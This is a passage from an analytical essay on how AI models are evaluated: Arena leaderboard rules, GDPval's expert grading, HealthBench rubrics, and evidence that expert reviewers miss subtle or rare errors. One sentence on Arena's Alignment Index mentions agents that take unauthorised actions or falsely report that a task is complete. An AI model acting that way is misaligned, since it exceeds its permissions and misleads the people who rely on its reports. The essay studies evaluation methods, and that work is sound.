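Part of the dispute is about definitions. LMArena complains that the paper gives open models 8.8% of the data when the true figure is 40.9%. In the paper, 8.9% is the share for fully open-source models alone, and adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%. LMArena also responds to the criticism about access, saying that any company may test private variants, that its rules have been public since March 2024, and that it shows leading models more often to give visitors better answers. It notes that it had tested nine unreleased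 models for Cohere since January 2025. Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, though others came from universities and a non-profit institute.

Retiring models can also distort the rankings. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, though its code listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley–Terry model can compare models that were never paired, but only if the test conditions stay the same. The share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A multilingual model that left the site early would have a rating based mostly on English requests and no chance to improve it. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues found that retiring one halfway through such a shift also changed the order of the other three.

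### The site's rules and rankings in late 2026

The operators have adopted some of the critics' proposals. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the rules as of April 2026. A model can enter the public ranking only if people can use it or soon will, and a developer that enters one early must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. The written confirmation directly addresses the Llama 4 problem. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena labels its score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, which reduces the role of luck in a selected score.

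Arena still lets developers test several variants and withdraw the ones they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and to limit the number of variants tested at a time, for example to three, but its rules include neither change. Arena also still gives developers the conversations from their private tests.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists several attempts to improve the vote data. In July 2025, Arena began limiting how often the most common requests count, which removes about 10% of votes, and strengthened its filter for conversations in which users try to identify the model. Since September 2025, it has also removed votes from people whose choices look arbitrary.

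New ways of collecting votes have brought new biases. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through. These comparisons are useful because they have longer and harder requests, but voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had already been talking to. Arena now corrects for both effects the same way it corrects for length.

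The site has also moved away from a single ranking. In November 2025 it introduced Arena Expert, which uses only the 5.5% of requests that seem to need the most specialised reasoning, and eight rankings for occupational fields such as law and medicine. Arena sorts the requests into these fields, but unlike in grading by professionals, the person voting on a medical answer need not be a doctor. The new rankings also have fewer votes, which makes their scores less precise. A model with a margin of error of 5 points overall would have one of about 21 points on Arena Expert if it received the usual share of such requests.

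Arena no longer relies on preference alone to evaluate agents. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, measures behaviour during real tasks, including whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to repeat a request. These measures have needed fixes too. One of them, "steerability", originally counted only how well an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so an agent that got everything right the first time earned no credit. Arena changed this in September. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as taking unauthorised actions or falsely reporting that a task is complete. Votes may not reveal a false report, because a user who believes it might well vote for the agent that made it.

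Arena now presents its text ranking as answering the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" This is a narrower claim than being the best model overall, and the November results suggest why the difference matters. IT之家 lists the same score, 1,503, for Claude Fable 5.2, which had just entered the ranking, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had entered in February. No OpenAI model was in the top ten, although GPT-6 Astra had been in the ranking since September and had nearly completed FrontierMath's hardest tier. One plausible explanation is that all the leading models now handle many everyday requests well, so visitors choose between two good answers largely by taste. Another is that visitors don't notice some differences in quality between answers.

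## Grading by professionals in their own field

Some evaluators pay experts to grade answers in the field in which they work or hold a degree, rather than counting visitors' votes. They also give the experts time to check the work. OpenAI built two large tests around such experts in 2025. In GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with another professional's. In HealthBench, physicians write the marking criteria and a model applies them.

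### A professional's work as the standard

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, they chose the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total pay, which gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and audio technicians. They then recruited people with at least four years in one of these jobs to write tasks based on their own work. They accepted fewer than one applicant in ten, and the average recruit had 14 years of experience.

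Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product that the professional made in response. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. Reviewers checked each of the 1,320 tasks at least three times. OpenAI released 220 of them, five per occupation, and the published results come from this smaller set.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces a task for an audio technician, who has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band of five. Both singers wear earpieces, so each singer's microphone signal has to be split. The drummer needs a floor speaker at about ten o'clock. The bass player also plays the accordion and acoustic guitar, and each needs a DI box, which connects an instrument to the sound system. The technician has to number the floor speakers counterclockwise from one side of the stage.

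No answer key could cover every acceptable drawing, and a casual voter might pick the prettier one. An audio technician would notice a missing DI box and know that it matters more than a badly drawn drum kit.

Because experts can judge how serious a mistake is, Patwardhan and colleagues had more of them review the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional. The most common rating was that GPT-5's work was acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings called it unfit for use, including roughly 3% that called it catastrophic, a category that covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's work.

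### The cost of 1,980 comparisons

Each model attempted all 220 tasks three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the professional's work without being told which was which. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Graders took an average of 109 minutes the first time they judged a task. At that pace, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours, or 1.7 years of full-time work, which is more than twice the roughly 1,480 hours the professionals took to do all the tasks.

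Patwardhan and colleagues value one review at $86, based on median wages for each occupation, which implies a cost of about $170,000 per model. The actual cost could be lower, because graders who return to the same task already know the files, or higher, because experienced professionals earn more than the median. Either way, it is far more than the roughly $5,000 that Laban and colleagues estimated for 200,000 simulated conversations.

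Checking and redoing a model's work also use up most of the time it saves. GPT-5 finished a task about 90 times faster than a professional, in roughly 4.5 minutes instead of 404. Suppose a professional reviews GPT-5's work, which takes 109 minutes, and redoes the task whenever the result is worse than their own would have been. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so the professional has to redo 61% of tasks. The average time is then 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5%, the professional would have been faster working alone.

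This calculation assumes that the reviewer always recognises inferior work. It also leaves out the cost of a dangerous mistake that gets through.

### What 71% agreement means

Agreement between two experts who graded the same piece of work was 70.8%, including partial credit. Each expert could prefer the model's work, prefer the professional's, or call a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues counted identical verdicts as full agreement, a tie and a preference as half, and opposite preferences as none.

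Choosing at random between the two pieces of work would produce 50% agreement, and choosing at random among all three verdicts would produce 56% because of the partial credit. The experts therefore got only 34% to 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Their agreement was no higher than the 72.6% among the contractors who trained InstructGPT, although the professional tasks are much longer and probably harder to judge.

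Patwardhan and colleagues considered the usual chance-corrected statistics less suitable because the graders' verdicts have an order, with a tie falling between a win for the model and a win for the professional. But versions of these statistics exist for ordered ratings, and reporting one would have been useful because chance agreement varies between models. GPT-4o, for example, had a win rate of 12.5%. Ignoring ties, two graders who voted for the professional at random 87.5% of the time, without opening the files, would agree in 78% of cases. High agreement about a weak model is therefore poor evidence of careful reading, and the experts did agree most about the weaker models.

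Suppose every comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and each grader independently finds it with probability p. Two graders then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 71% when p is about 82%. A majority of three such graders would be right about 92% of the time.

Like random mistakes in Chatbot Arena votes, errors of this kind also pull win rates towards 50%, which makes the weaker side look better than it is. If a model's work is better on 30% of tasks, graders who are right 82% of the time will prefer it in about 37% of comparisons (0.3 × 0.82 + 0.7 × 0.18). Hiring more graders of the same quality would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 30%.

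Chance affects the overall results less than a single verdict. If all 1,980 comparisons were independent, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But they come from only 220 tasks, and if the task alone determined the winner, the standard error would be 3.4 points. A ten-point lead between two models is therefore probably real, but a two-point lead may be due to chance.

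### Appearance, accuracy and imperfect blinding

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the original study. Graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better. Its particular strength was appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5's was accuracy, which in the original paper covered following instructions as well as calculating correctly. Claude led on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, and GPT-5 led on plain text, which has little layout to judge. (The researchers ran Claude through its consumer website to use a new feature for creating files, so the website may deserve some of the credit.)

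In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues name following instructions as GPT-5's strength instead. They also had a model sort the reasons that graders gave for their verdicts. Adding up its categories gives the following shares of all comparisons:

| Fault cited by graders | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Failure to follow instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% |
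| Formatting faults | 3.5% | 5.9% |

These figures don't support the new description, since graders faulted GPT-5 for missing instructions slightly more often than they faulted Claude. They barely support the old description either. The gap in factual errors, 53 cases against 44, could easily be chance, though the difference in formatting is clearer.

Appearance is a legitimate part of professional work, because a client may be unable to use a slide with half its text cut off. But it also affects the win rate, which is therefore an uncertain measure of whether the content is right. Stray black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs until the researchers introduced a new prompt, most of it about checking the layout. The prompt eliminated the squares and raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points.

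Patwardhan and colleagues conclude from the sorted reasons that factual errors are relatively rare. But the count includes only errors that a grader noticed and thought worth mentioning, and experiments with planted errors show that careful readers can miss many.

Graders could also sometimes guess where the work came from. The researchers removed model names from the files but left the style and content alone. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who recognises a model's work may judge it more harshly or more generously, and the study doesn't measure which.

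In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) write that little is known about what GDPval's graders were told to look for, so the graders may have judged as a paying customer would or reacted to superficial features.

### What the professional tasks leave out

The 30 tasks per occupation are a small sample of any job. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that GDPval excludes physical work and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, personal data, specialised company software or talking to other people.

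They also give the model all the information it needs in one request and let it respond only once. In practice, working out what the client wants can be a large part of the job. When they cut the requests to 42% of their original length, omitting details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. Laban and colleagues also found that models did worse when they didn't have all the details at the start.

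Scores have risen quickly on the tasks that remain. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had matched or beaten the professionals in 74% of comparisons, according to Brand and Burnham. They compared GDPval with two other tests of paid work:

| Test | Kind of work | Average time for a person | Judge | Top score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office work in 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts | 74% |
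| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | A model with a rubric | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance design, video and other media | 29 hours | Experts | 4% |

Experts judge the work in both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, so most of the gap between 74% and 4% presumably comes from differences in the tasks. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are longer and mostly visual, and Brand and Burnham suspect that the software provided for the test limited the models' performance. A model that matches professionals on GDPval may therefore not match them on other digital work.

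Counting ties along with wins also affects how models compare. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%. The gap is ten points on wins alone and three when ties count. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark shows the win rate by default. Brand and Burnham prefer to include ties, because some tasks leave little room to improve on a professional's work. Including ties seems right for judging whether a model can do the job, while the win rate is more useful for choosing between models that can.

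### GDPval without the professionals

Newer models mostly appear on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. It uses the 220 public tasks, but models grade the work instead of people. Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge in the first version, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. In the current version, a panel of models compares the work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

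In the November 2026 ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 1,856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of the three could be due to chance.

These ratings measure something different from OpenAI's figures. The 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro is the share of comparisons in which professionals found its work at least as good as another professional's. The 1,866 for Claude Opus 5.5 is based on how often model judges preferred its work to that of other models. The June 2026 version set human experts' work at roughly 1,000 points, so readers could at least compare models with people. The current scale instead fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600.

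Replacing professional graders with automated judges makes it affordable to test dozens of models, but the ranking then depends on how closely the judges' grades match those of professionals. OpenAI's experimental grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader did worse on strong OpenAI models.

### Marking a medical answer with a rubric

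HealthBench grades answers with a rubric, a written list of criteria with points, instead of an overall preference. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to produce 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages. Each ends with a message the model must answer. The physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, about ten on average and 48,562 in total, according to TechRound. A criterion is worth up to ten points, and some carry penalties.

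Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an independent version of the test, explains the scoring with an example. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin. She is afraid of needles, worries about low blood sugar and asks what she should know. The answer is marked on six criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why insulin is needed | 5 |
| Explains how to monitor blood sugar safely | 7 |
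| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
| Recommends asking a health professional about the dose | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Is too technical | −2 |

The score is the points earned divided by the 22 positive points available. An answer that meets the first four criteria and incurs no penalty scores 22/22, or 1. The same answer with an invented fact scores 14/22, or 0.64. An accurate but brief answer that only explains why insulin is needed and recommends asking about the dose scores 9/22, or 0.41.

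The long answer with an invented fact therefore scores higher than the short accurate one, even though the patient might be much safer with the short one, depending on what was invented. The physicians set the points by judging how much each fault matters before anyone has seen the answer. A grader reading the finished answer could decide that this particular invention was dangerous enough to make the whole answer worthless.

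The advantage of a rubric is that the experts do most of their work only once. A model, GPT-4.1, then applies their criteria to each new assistant's answers. Some criteria take little medical knowledge to apply, such as whether an answer mentions needles, but checking for invented clinical information requires knowing what is true. A rubric is also good at revealing omissions, which a user can easily overlook because nothing in the answer is wrong.

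### Physicians against the models

OpenAI also had physicians answer the questions themselves, and Inspect Evals lists their scores. Physicians working alone scored 0.13. When they could use answers from models available in September 2024, they scored 0.31, and The Decoder reports that their edits improved those older answers. With answers from the April 2025 models they scored 0.48, while the models alone scored 0.49.

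The low score for unaided physicians is a poor measure of their medical skill because, as OpenAI acknowledges, doctors don't normally answer patients in long chat messages. The scoring also favours thorough answers, since completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria and accuracy for 33%. A doctor who gives a patient only the two most important facts loses points for leaving out the rest. Artificial Analysis now adjusts HealthBench scores for length.

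It is more surprising that physicians who saw the April 2025 models' answers couldn't improve them on average. Those answers scored 0.49, or about half of the available points, and other physicians had thought the missing points worth including when they wrote the criteria. The physicians editing the answers didn't have the criteria, and some may have judged that a longer answer wouldn't help. Their editing no longer raised the score, but that doesn't show they had nothing useful to add.

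OpenAI released a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, in 2026. It has 525 cases from three kinds of clinical work: consultations, documentation and medical research. About a third of the cases come from physicians who were trying to make models fail. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) made the human comparison fairer by giving the questions to physicians in the relevant specialty, with web access and no time limit.

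The physicians' answers scored 43.7 out of 100, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and 59.0 when used within OpenAI's product for clinicians. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8. These results make it less plausible that physicians scored lower on the original test because they lacked time or specialist knowledge. But the models may still have an advantage in writing long, complete answers. OpenAI designed the test and sells the top-scoring product, and it is unclear how much of the clinical version's 11-point gain would carry over to practice.

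### Where physicians disagree

OpenAI had physicians check whether answers met 34 widely applicable criteria and compared their verdicts with the grading model's. It reported that physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, about as often as the model agreed with them.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed the 60,896 individual judgements. Most cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. That implies agreement of about 78%, above OpenAI's range, so the two calculations must differ. Even 78% is modest compared with the agreement expected by chance. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people doing so at random would agree in 0.77² + 0.23², or 65% of cases. The physicians' agreement was a little over a third of the way from 65% to 100%, much like that of the professionals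 who graded GDPval.

Such disagreement is common in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies were 75.3% concordant overall, but only 48% for one borderline category.

Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain very little of the disagreement in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to differences between physicians, 15.8% to differences between criteria, and the remaining 81.8% to the particular case. Part of that remainder arises because some answers meet a criterion that others fail. Judging by how often the graders split, about 70% of the remainder is disagreement.

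Missing information or ambiguity in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree. The odds were no higher when medicine itself had no settled answer. One possible reason is that physicians can agree that the assistant should admit uncertainty, even if they would treat the patient differently. But if a patient hasn't said whether she is pregnant, one physician may want the assistant to ask, while another is satisfied with general advice. Test designers could reduce this disagreement by supplying the missing facts, but that would make the test less like real conversations. The gain would also be small, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

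### When experts can reasonably differ

Some disagreements would remain even if both experts had read everything carefully. One housing adviser may prefer a firm letter to the landlord because the tenant has already waited two months, while another prefers a friendly one because the tenant wants to renew the lease.

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied empathic communication, where such differences are common. Three experts rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The experts answered 21 questions drawn from four rating schemes. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalizes large gaps between ratings more than small ones.

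The median was 0.58, but agreement varied greatly between questions:

| What the experts rated | Agreement (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|
| Offering practical advice | 0.77 |
| Exploring the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding | 0.43 |
| Communicating an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.29 |

Readers can see in the text whether a reply gives advice or asks questions, but whether it conveys understanding depends partly on how a distressed person would take it, and two competent readers can imagine different reactions. Kumar and colleagues also attribute some of the low scores to vague definitions, so the experts might have agreed more if the question had been better written.

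Carelessness is a less likely explanation for the experts' disagreement. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro and crowd workers rate the same conversations. Gemini's ratings tended to match the experts' on the questions where the experts agreed with each other, and to differ on the rest (a correlation of 0.67 across the 21 questions). For the crowd workers, the correlation was 0.17. If the experts had disagreed mainly because they were tired or distracted, there would be little reason for the same questions to be hard for Gemini.

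Asking more questions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In one scheme, experts rate replies on nine questions, including whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed and accepted. Their ratings on eight of the nine overlapped so much that the separate scores added little information.

Averaging the verdicts can also hide a meaningful disagreement. If 70% of housing advisers prefer one letter and 30% prefer another, the minority may have a different kind of tenant in mind. An assistant trained only on the majority view would then serve those tenants badly, so publishing the split would be more useful than reporting only which letter most advisers preferred.

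The agreement rates for GDPval and HealthBench don't distinguish disagreements caused by an overlooked mistake from those caused by a difference in taste. GDPval's graders write down their reasons, so when two of them disagree, researchers could show each the other's reasons and let them reconsider. A grader who had missed a wrong total in a spreadsheet would probably change the verdict, but one who preferred a gentler letter would probably keep it.

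## Why expert readers miss subtle errors

Comparing graders' reasons reveals a mistake only if at least one grader noticed it. Tests with planted errors can also reveal mistakes that every grader missed.

### Known errors in research reports

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on deep research reports, the long, referenced surveys that some assistants write after searching the literature. They recruited PhD students as specialists in fields such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health. Each student wrote six research questions in an area where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. Three AI systems wrote reports on these questions, and each student picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set contains 15 reports, so it probably reflects the work of only about five people.

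The students judged whether published research supported individual sentences from the reports. The 621 sentences in the test set included 143 hidden tests, for which the researchers knew the correct answers. They had confirmed that 23 of these were true and altered the other 120 to make them false. One alteration changed the frequency of antibiotic resistance genes in certain soils from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. Another swapped the findings of two studies. A third made perseverance the main factor in language learners' listening scores, when the original sentence had listed it as one of several. The students knew about the hidden tests and knew that they had to pass them to receive full payment.

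Working alone, the students judged 60.8% of the hidden sentences correctly. They then went through three rounds of auditing, each with a stronger model or search method. In each round, the model searched the literature and gave a verdict on every sentence, with reasons. Where the model's verdict differed from the current one, the student compared the arguments and decided whether to switch.

| Stage | Correct, out of 143 | Accuracy |
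|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 87 | 60.8% |
| After the first audit | 115 | 80.4% |
| After the second audit | 122 | 85.3% |
| After the third audit | 130 | 90.9% |
| Someone who rejects every sentence | 120 | 83.9% |

The last row provides a baseline for the published accuracy figures. Someone who rejected every sentence without opening a source would have scored higher than the students did, both when they worked alone and after the first audit. The researchers aimed for four false sentences to each true one, and at that ratio rejecting everything scores 80%. Accuracy on these tests therefore depends partly on how suspicious the students were, and some of the improvement could have come from students becoming more suspicious as they watched models reject claims.

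The students' choices in the first audit don't rule this out. Students switched to the right answer on 32 of the 40 hidden sentences where they had been wrong and the model was right, and they kept their answer on 19 of the 23 where they had been right and the model was wrong. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the students weighed the arguments, which seems likely. But most of the hidden sentences were false, so students who simply leaned towards rejecting sentences would have produced much the same pattern.

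Suspicion can't explain the whole result, because nobody can score above 120 without recognising some of the true sentences. Rejecting everything would also have been a poor strategy for the full set, because it would have been wrong for about 59% of the 621 sentences. According to the final verdicts, the other 41% were unsupported, including 27% of the sentences that the researchers hadn't altered.

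The accuracy figures also limit what the catch rate could have been. Students working alone caught 64 of the 120 planted errors (53%) if they judged all 23 true sentences correctly, and 87 (73%) if they wrongly rejected all 23. So they missed between 27% and 47% of the planted errors in their own specialties. After the third audit they had caught at least 107 (89%). Publishing the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately would have made these results much easier to interpret.

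About a month later, the researchers showed the students the hidden sentences and explained how they had made them. The students accepted the intended answer for 99.3% of them, so the planted errors weren't matters of opinion.

Huang and colleagues deliberately chose students because senior researchers in an earlier trial had often been less alert to fine details. That trial wasn't a controlled comparison, so professors might still beat the students' low unaided score, but there is no evidence here that they would.

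### Obvious errors disappear first

Developers can most easily find and fix the mistakes that any reader would notice, so the errors that remain in a good model tend to be harder to spot. The Information's *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* quotes an expert who helped train OpenAI's models. He could think of three or four linguistics tasks a week that o3 couldn't do, but only one or two that GPT-5 couldn't. His experience suggests that the easy examples run out quickly, though he is only one person and was looking for tasks that a model fails rather than errors in a finished answer.

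In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how much the size of an error matters. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 educational videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, including factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw a model judge's scores and reasons, and rated how much they agreed with each score. The researchers had changed some of the model's scores by at least two points, leaving 26 usable planted errors. The raters knew the model could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

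If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a flag, the raters caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the model's sound scores. They caught 29% of errors when the score was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three, and 55% when it was off by four.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors of each size. At these rates, a reader catches 125 of the 300, or about 42%. If the developer then eliminates all the three-point and four-point errors, the reader catches only 29% of those that remain. A catch rate measured on the old model therefore doesn't apply to the new one, even though the reader is just as careful.

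The raters also did little about the errors they noticed. They could revise their own scores after seeing the model's, and did so in 21% of cases where the researchers had planted an error and 17% where the model's score was sound. Keeping their own score was often the right response to a bad suggestion, so the low revision rate doesn't mean the errors misled them. But an evaluator who looked only at revised scores would learn almost nothing about which model scores the raters distrusted.

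A wrong score for a video differs from a false statement in an answer, so these rates may not carry over to text. The reference scores are also uncertain, because one researcher set them while able to see the model's comments. However, the raters distinguished planted errors from sound scores about equally well under four other ways of setting the reference.

### Rare errors and the prevalence effect

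Better models also make fewer errors, and people are worse at finding rare things. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which people's miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the effect also occurs among experts doing their normal work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to a hospital's ordinary screening, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. Each added mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours, in which half the cases showed cancer.

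The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the special session. In the session, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, and at least one found each of the other eight, so the signs of cancer were visible in every image. False alarms were less common in normal work (20%) than in the session (27%), although that difference could be due to chance.

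People may miss rare problems for two main reasons. They may stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, or they may want stronger evidence before they report a problem. Wanting stronger evidence is often sensible. For example, a shadow might appear in 80% of scans with cancer and 5% of scans without it. If half of all patients have cancer, a patient with the shadow has a 94% chance of having it. If 1% do, the chance is only 14%. A radiologist who becomes more cautious about reporting such shadows will raise fewer false alarms but miss more cancers.

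Evans and colleagues couldn't change prevalence alone, because their low-prevalence condition was real work and their high-prevalence condition was plainly an experiment. They argue that readers should have been more motivated when the patients appeared real, which would have reduced the difference between the conditions, and this seems reasonable. Fifty cancers are a small sample, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites evidence of the same effect in trained transportation security officers.

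Rarity can also make people see targets that aren't there. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of how security professionals miss rare fake IDs, describes earlier experiments in which people sorting dots into blue and purple started calling some purple dots blue when blue ones became rare. A reviewer who finds almost nothing wrong in a report might similarly start flagging harmless wording, without necessarily catching more real errors.

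Research on automated help suggests that checking a model's work is similar to searching an X-ray, although people don't search text in quite the same way. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people looked for target letters in images where a mock model had drawn boxes around suspected targets. As the boxes became more accurate, people did better overall, but they also became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter.

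In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals, clinicians reported checking about 70% of AI-drafted text on average, although most had seen AI make clinically relevant errors. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more. The survey doesn't show whether clinicians left text unchecked out of carelessness or because they were sensibly concentrating on the riskier passages.

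The prevalence effect probably explains little of the students' 60.8% in DeepFact, because about two in five sentences there were unsupported. If the effect applies to reading, specialists would do worse on a report with only a few errors. The effect can also influence a model's training. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* that when people label data for rare events, the cases they miss become wrong labels that the next model learns from.

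Making people search longer hasn't solved the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several remedies that failed, including showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at and making them wait before answering. Adding known targets and giving immediate feedback on them worked better. Students searching for a rare letter T among Ls found more of the Ts when the researchers scattered these test cases through the task.

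However, when students had to look for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the test cases. If reading works the same way, planting wrong dates in a report would make reviewers better at finding wrong dates but might not help them notice an exaggerated conclusion. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

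### Hours of checking and narrow expertise

A careful reader may run out of time. In their first trial, Huang and colleagues found that a single report could contain hundreds of checkable statements, and that one difficult statement could take hours to check because the evidence was scattered across several technical papers. Their attention also faded during long sessions.

The time spent on DeepFact shows how long a thorough check would take. The project took more than 400 expert-hours, and the unaided first reading accounted for 65.5% of the specialists' time on the test set. Even if all 400 hours had gone into that set, the first reading would have averaged only about 25 minutes per sentence. At that pace, a report with 300 statements would take 125 hours to check. Few people would ask an assistant for a report if they then had to spend about three weeks of full-time work checking it.

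Checking AI output can take up the hours that the tools save, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). The article cites a March 2026 paper that found service workers neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Even people who know the problem well miss errors. The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality.

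Expertise is also narrower than job titles suggest. In the DeepFact trial, a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning was often slower and less accurate when checking a report on models that look up documents, even though both subjects belong to the same small area of computer science. Researchers who had changed topic also lost touch with recent work in their old one.

Adding a second expert helped less than one would expect. A second expert from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first. This deference raises the agreement rate without making the verdicts more accurate.

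In one biology video in EduPanel, the narrator says that DNA is copied in prophase I, an early stage of the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Cells actually copy their DNA before division begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video alone, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The model judge caught the mistake. The raters had teaching experience, but they had to assess videos in physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, and few people could check the facts in all four.

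Published expert labels may have the same limits. ExpertQA is a dataset in which specialists marked sentences from models' answers as correct or incorrect. Huang and colleagues took 200 sentences on which the specialists had given definite verdicts, and their automated checker disagreed with 90 of the labels. They set aside 14 sentences that made no checkable claim, then had experts recheck 30 of the remaining 76 without seeing the original label or the checker's verdict. The experts agreed with the checker on 28 of the 30.

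If that proportion held for all 76, about a third of the 200 labels would be wrong. That estimate is probably too high, because the experts could use language models for the recheck and may have repeated some of the checker's mistakes. The original dataset also doesn't give reasons that would help settle the disputes.

### Fluent answers and missing facts

A person who explains a technical subject such as optics clearly and uses the right terms has probably studied it. A language model can write equally well about things it gets right and things it gets wrong, so its good writing is a much less useful sign of knowledge.

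In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several assistants over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on how an answer looked and sounded, and they accepted wrong answers that were well written. They also confused separate qualities such as correctness, relevance and consistency. The researchers changed the tasks and the rating forms from round to round, so it is hard to say how much of the shift came from harder material.

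A fluent answer also makes readers less likely to think of an alternative. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that doctors put less effort into forming another interpretation when they are given a coherent recommendation, so they are more likely to accept the recommendation uncritically. RLHF may strengthen this tendency because it trains models to give answers that people rate highly.

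In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists judged a model's answers to questions about papers they had written themselves. One asked what a diffractive optic is, and the model's answer was that it changes light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffraction. All four are real optical processes, but a diffractive optic works by diffraction. The scientist caught the error, though a reader from another field could easily have taken the answer for a thorough definition.

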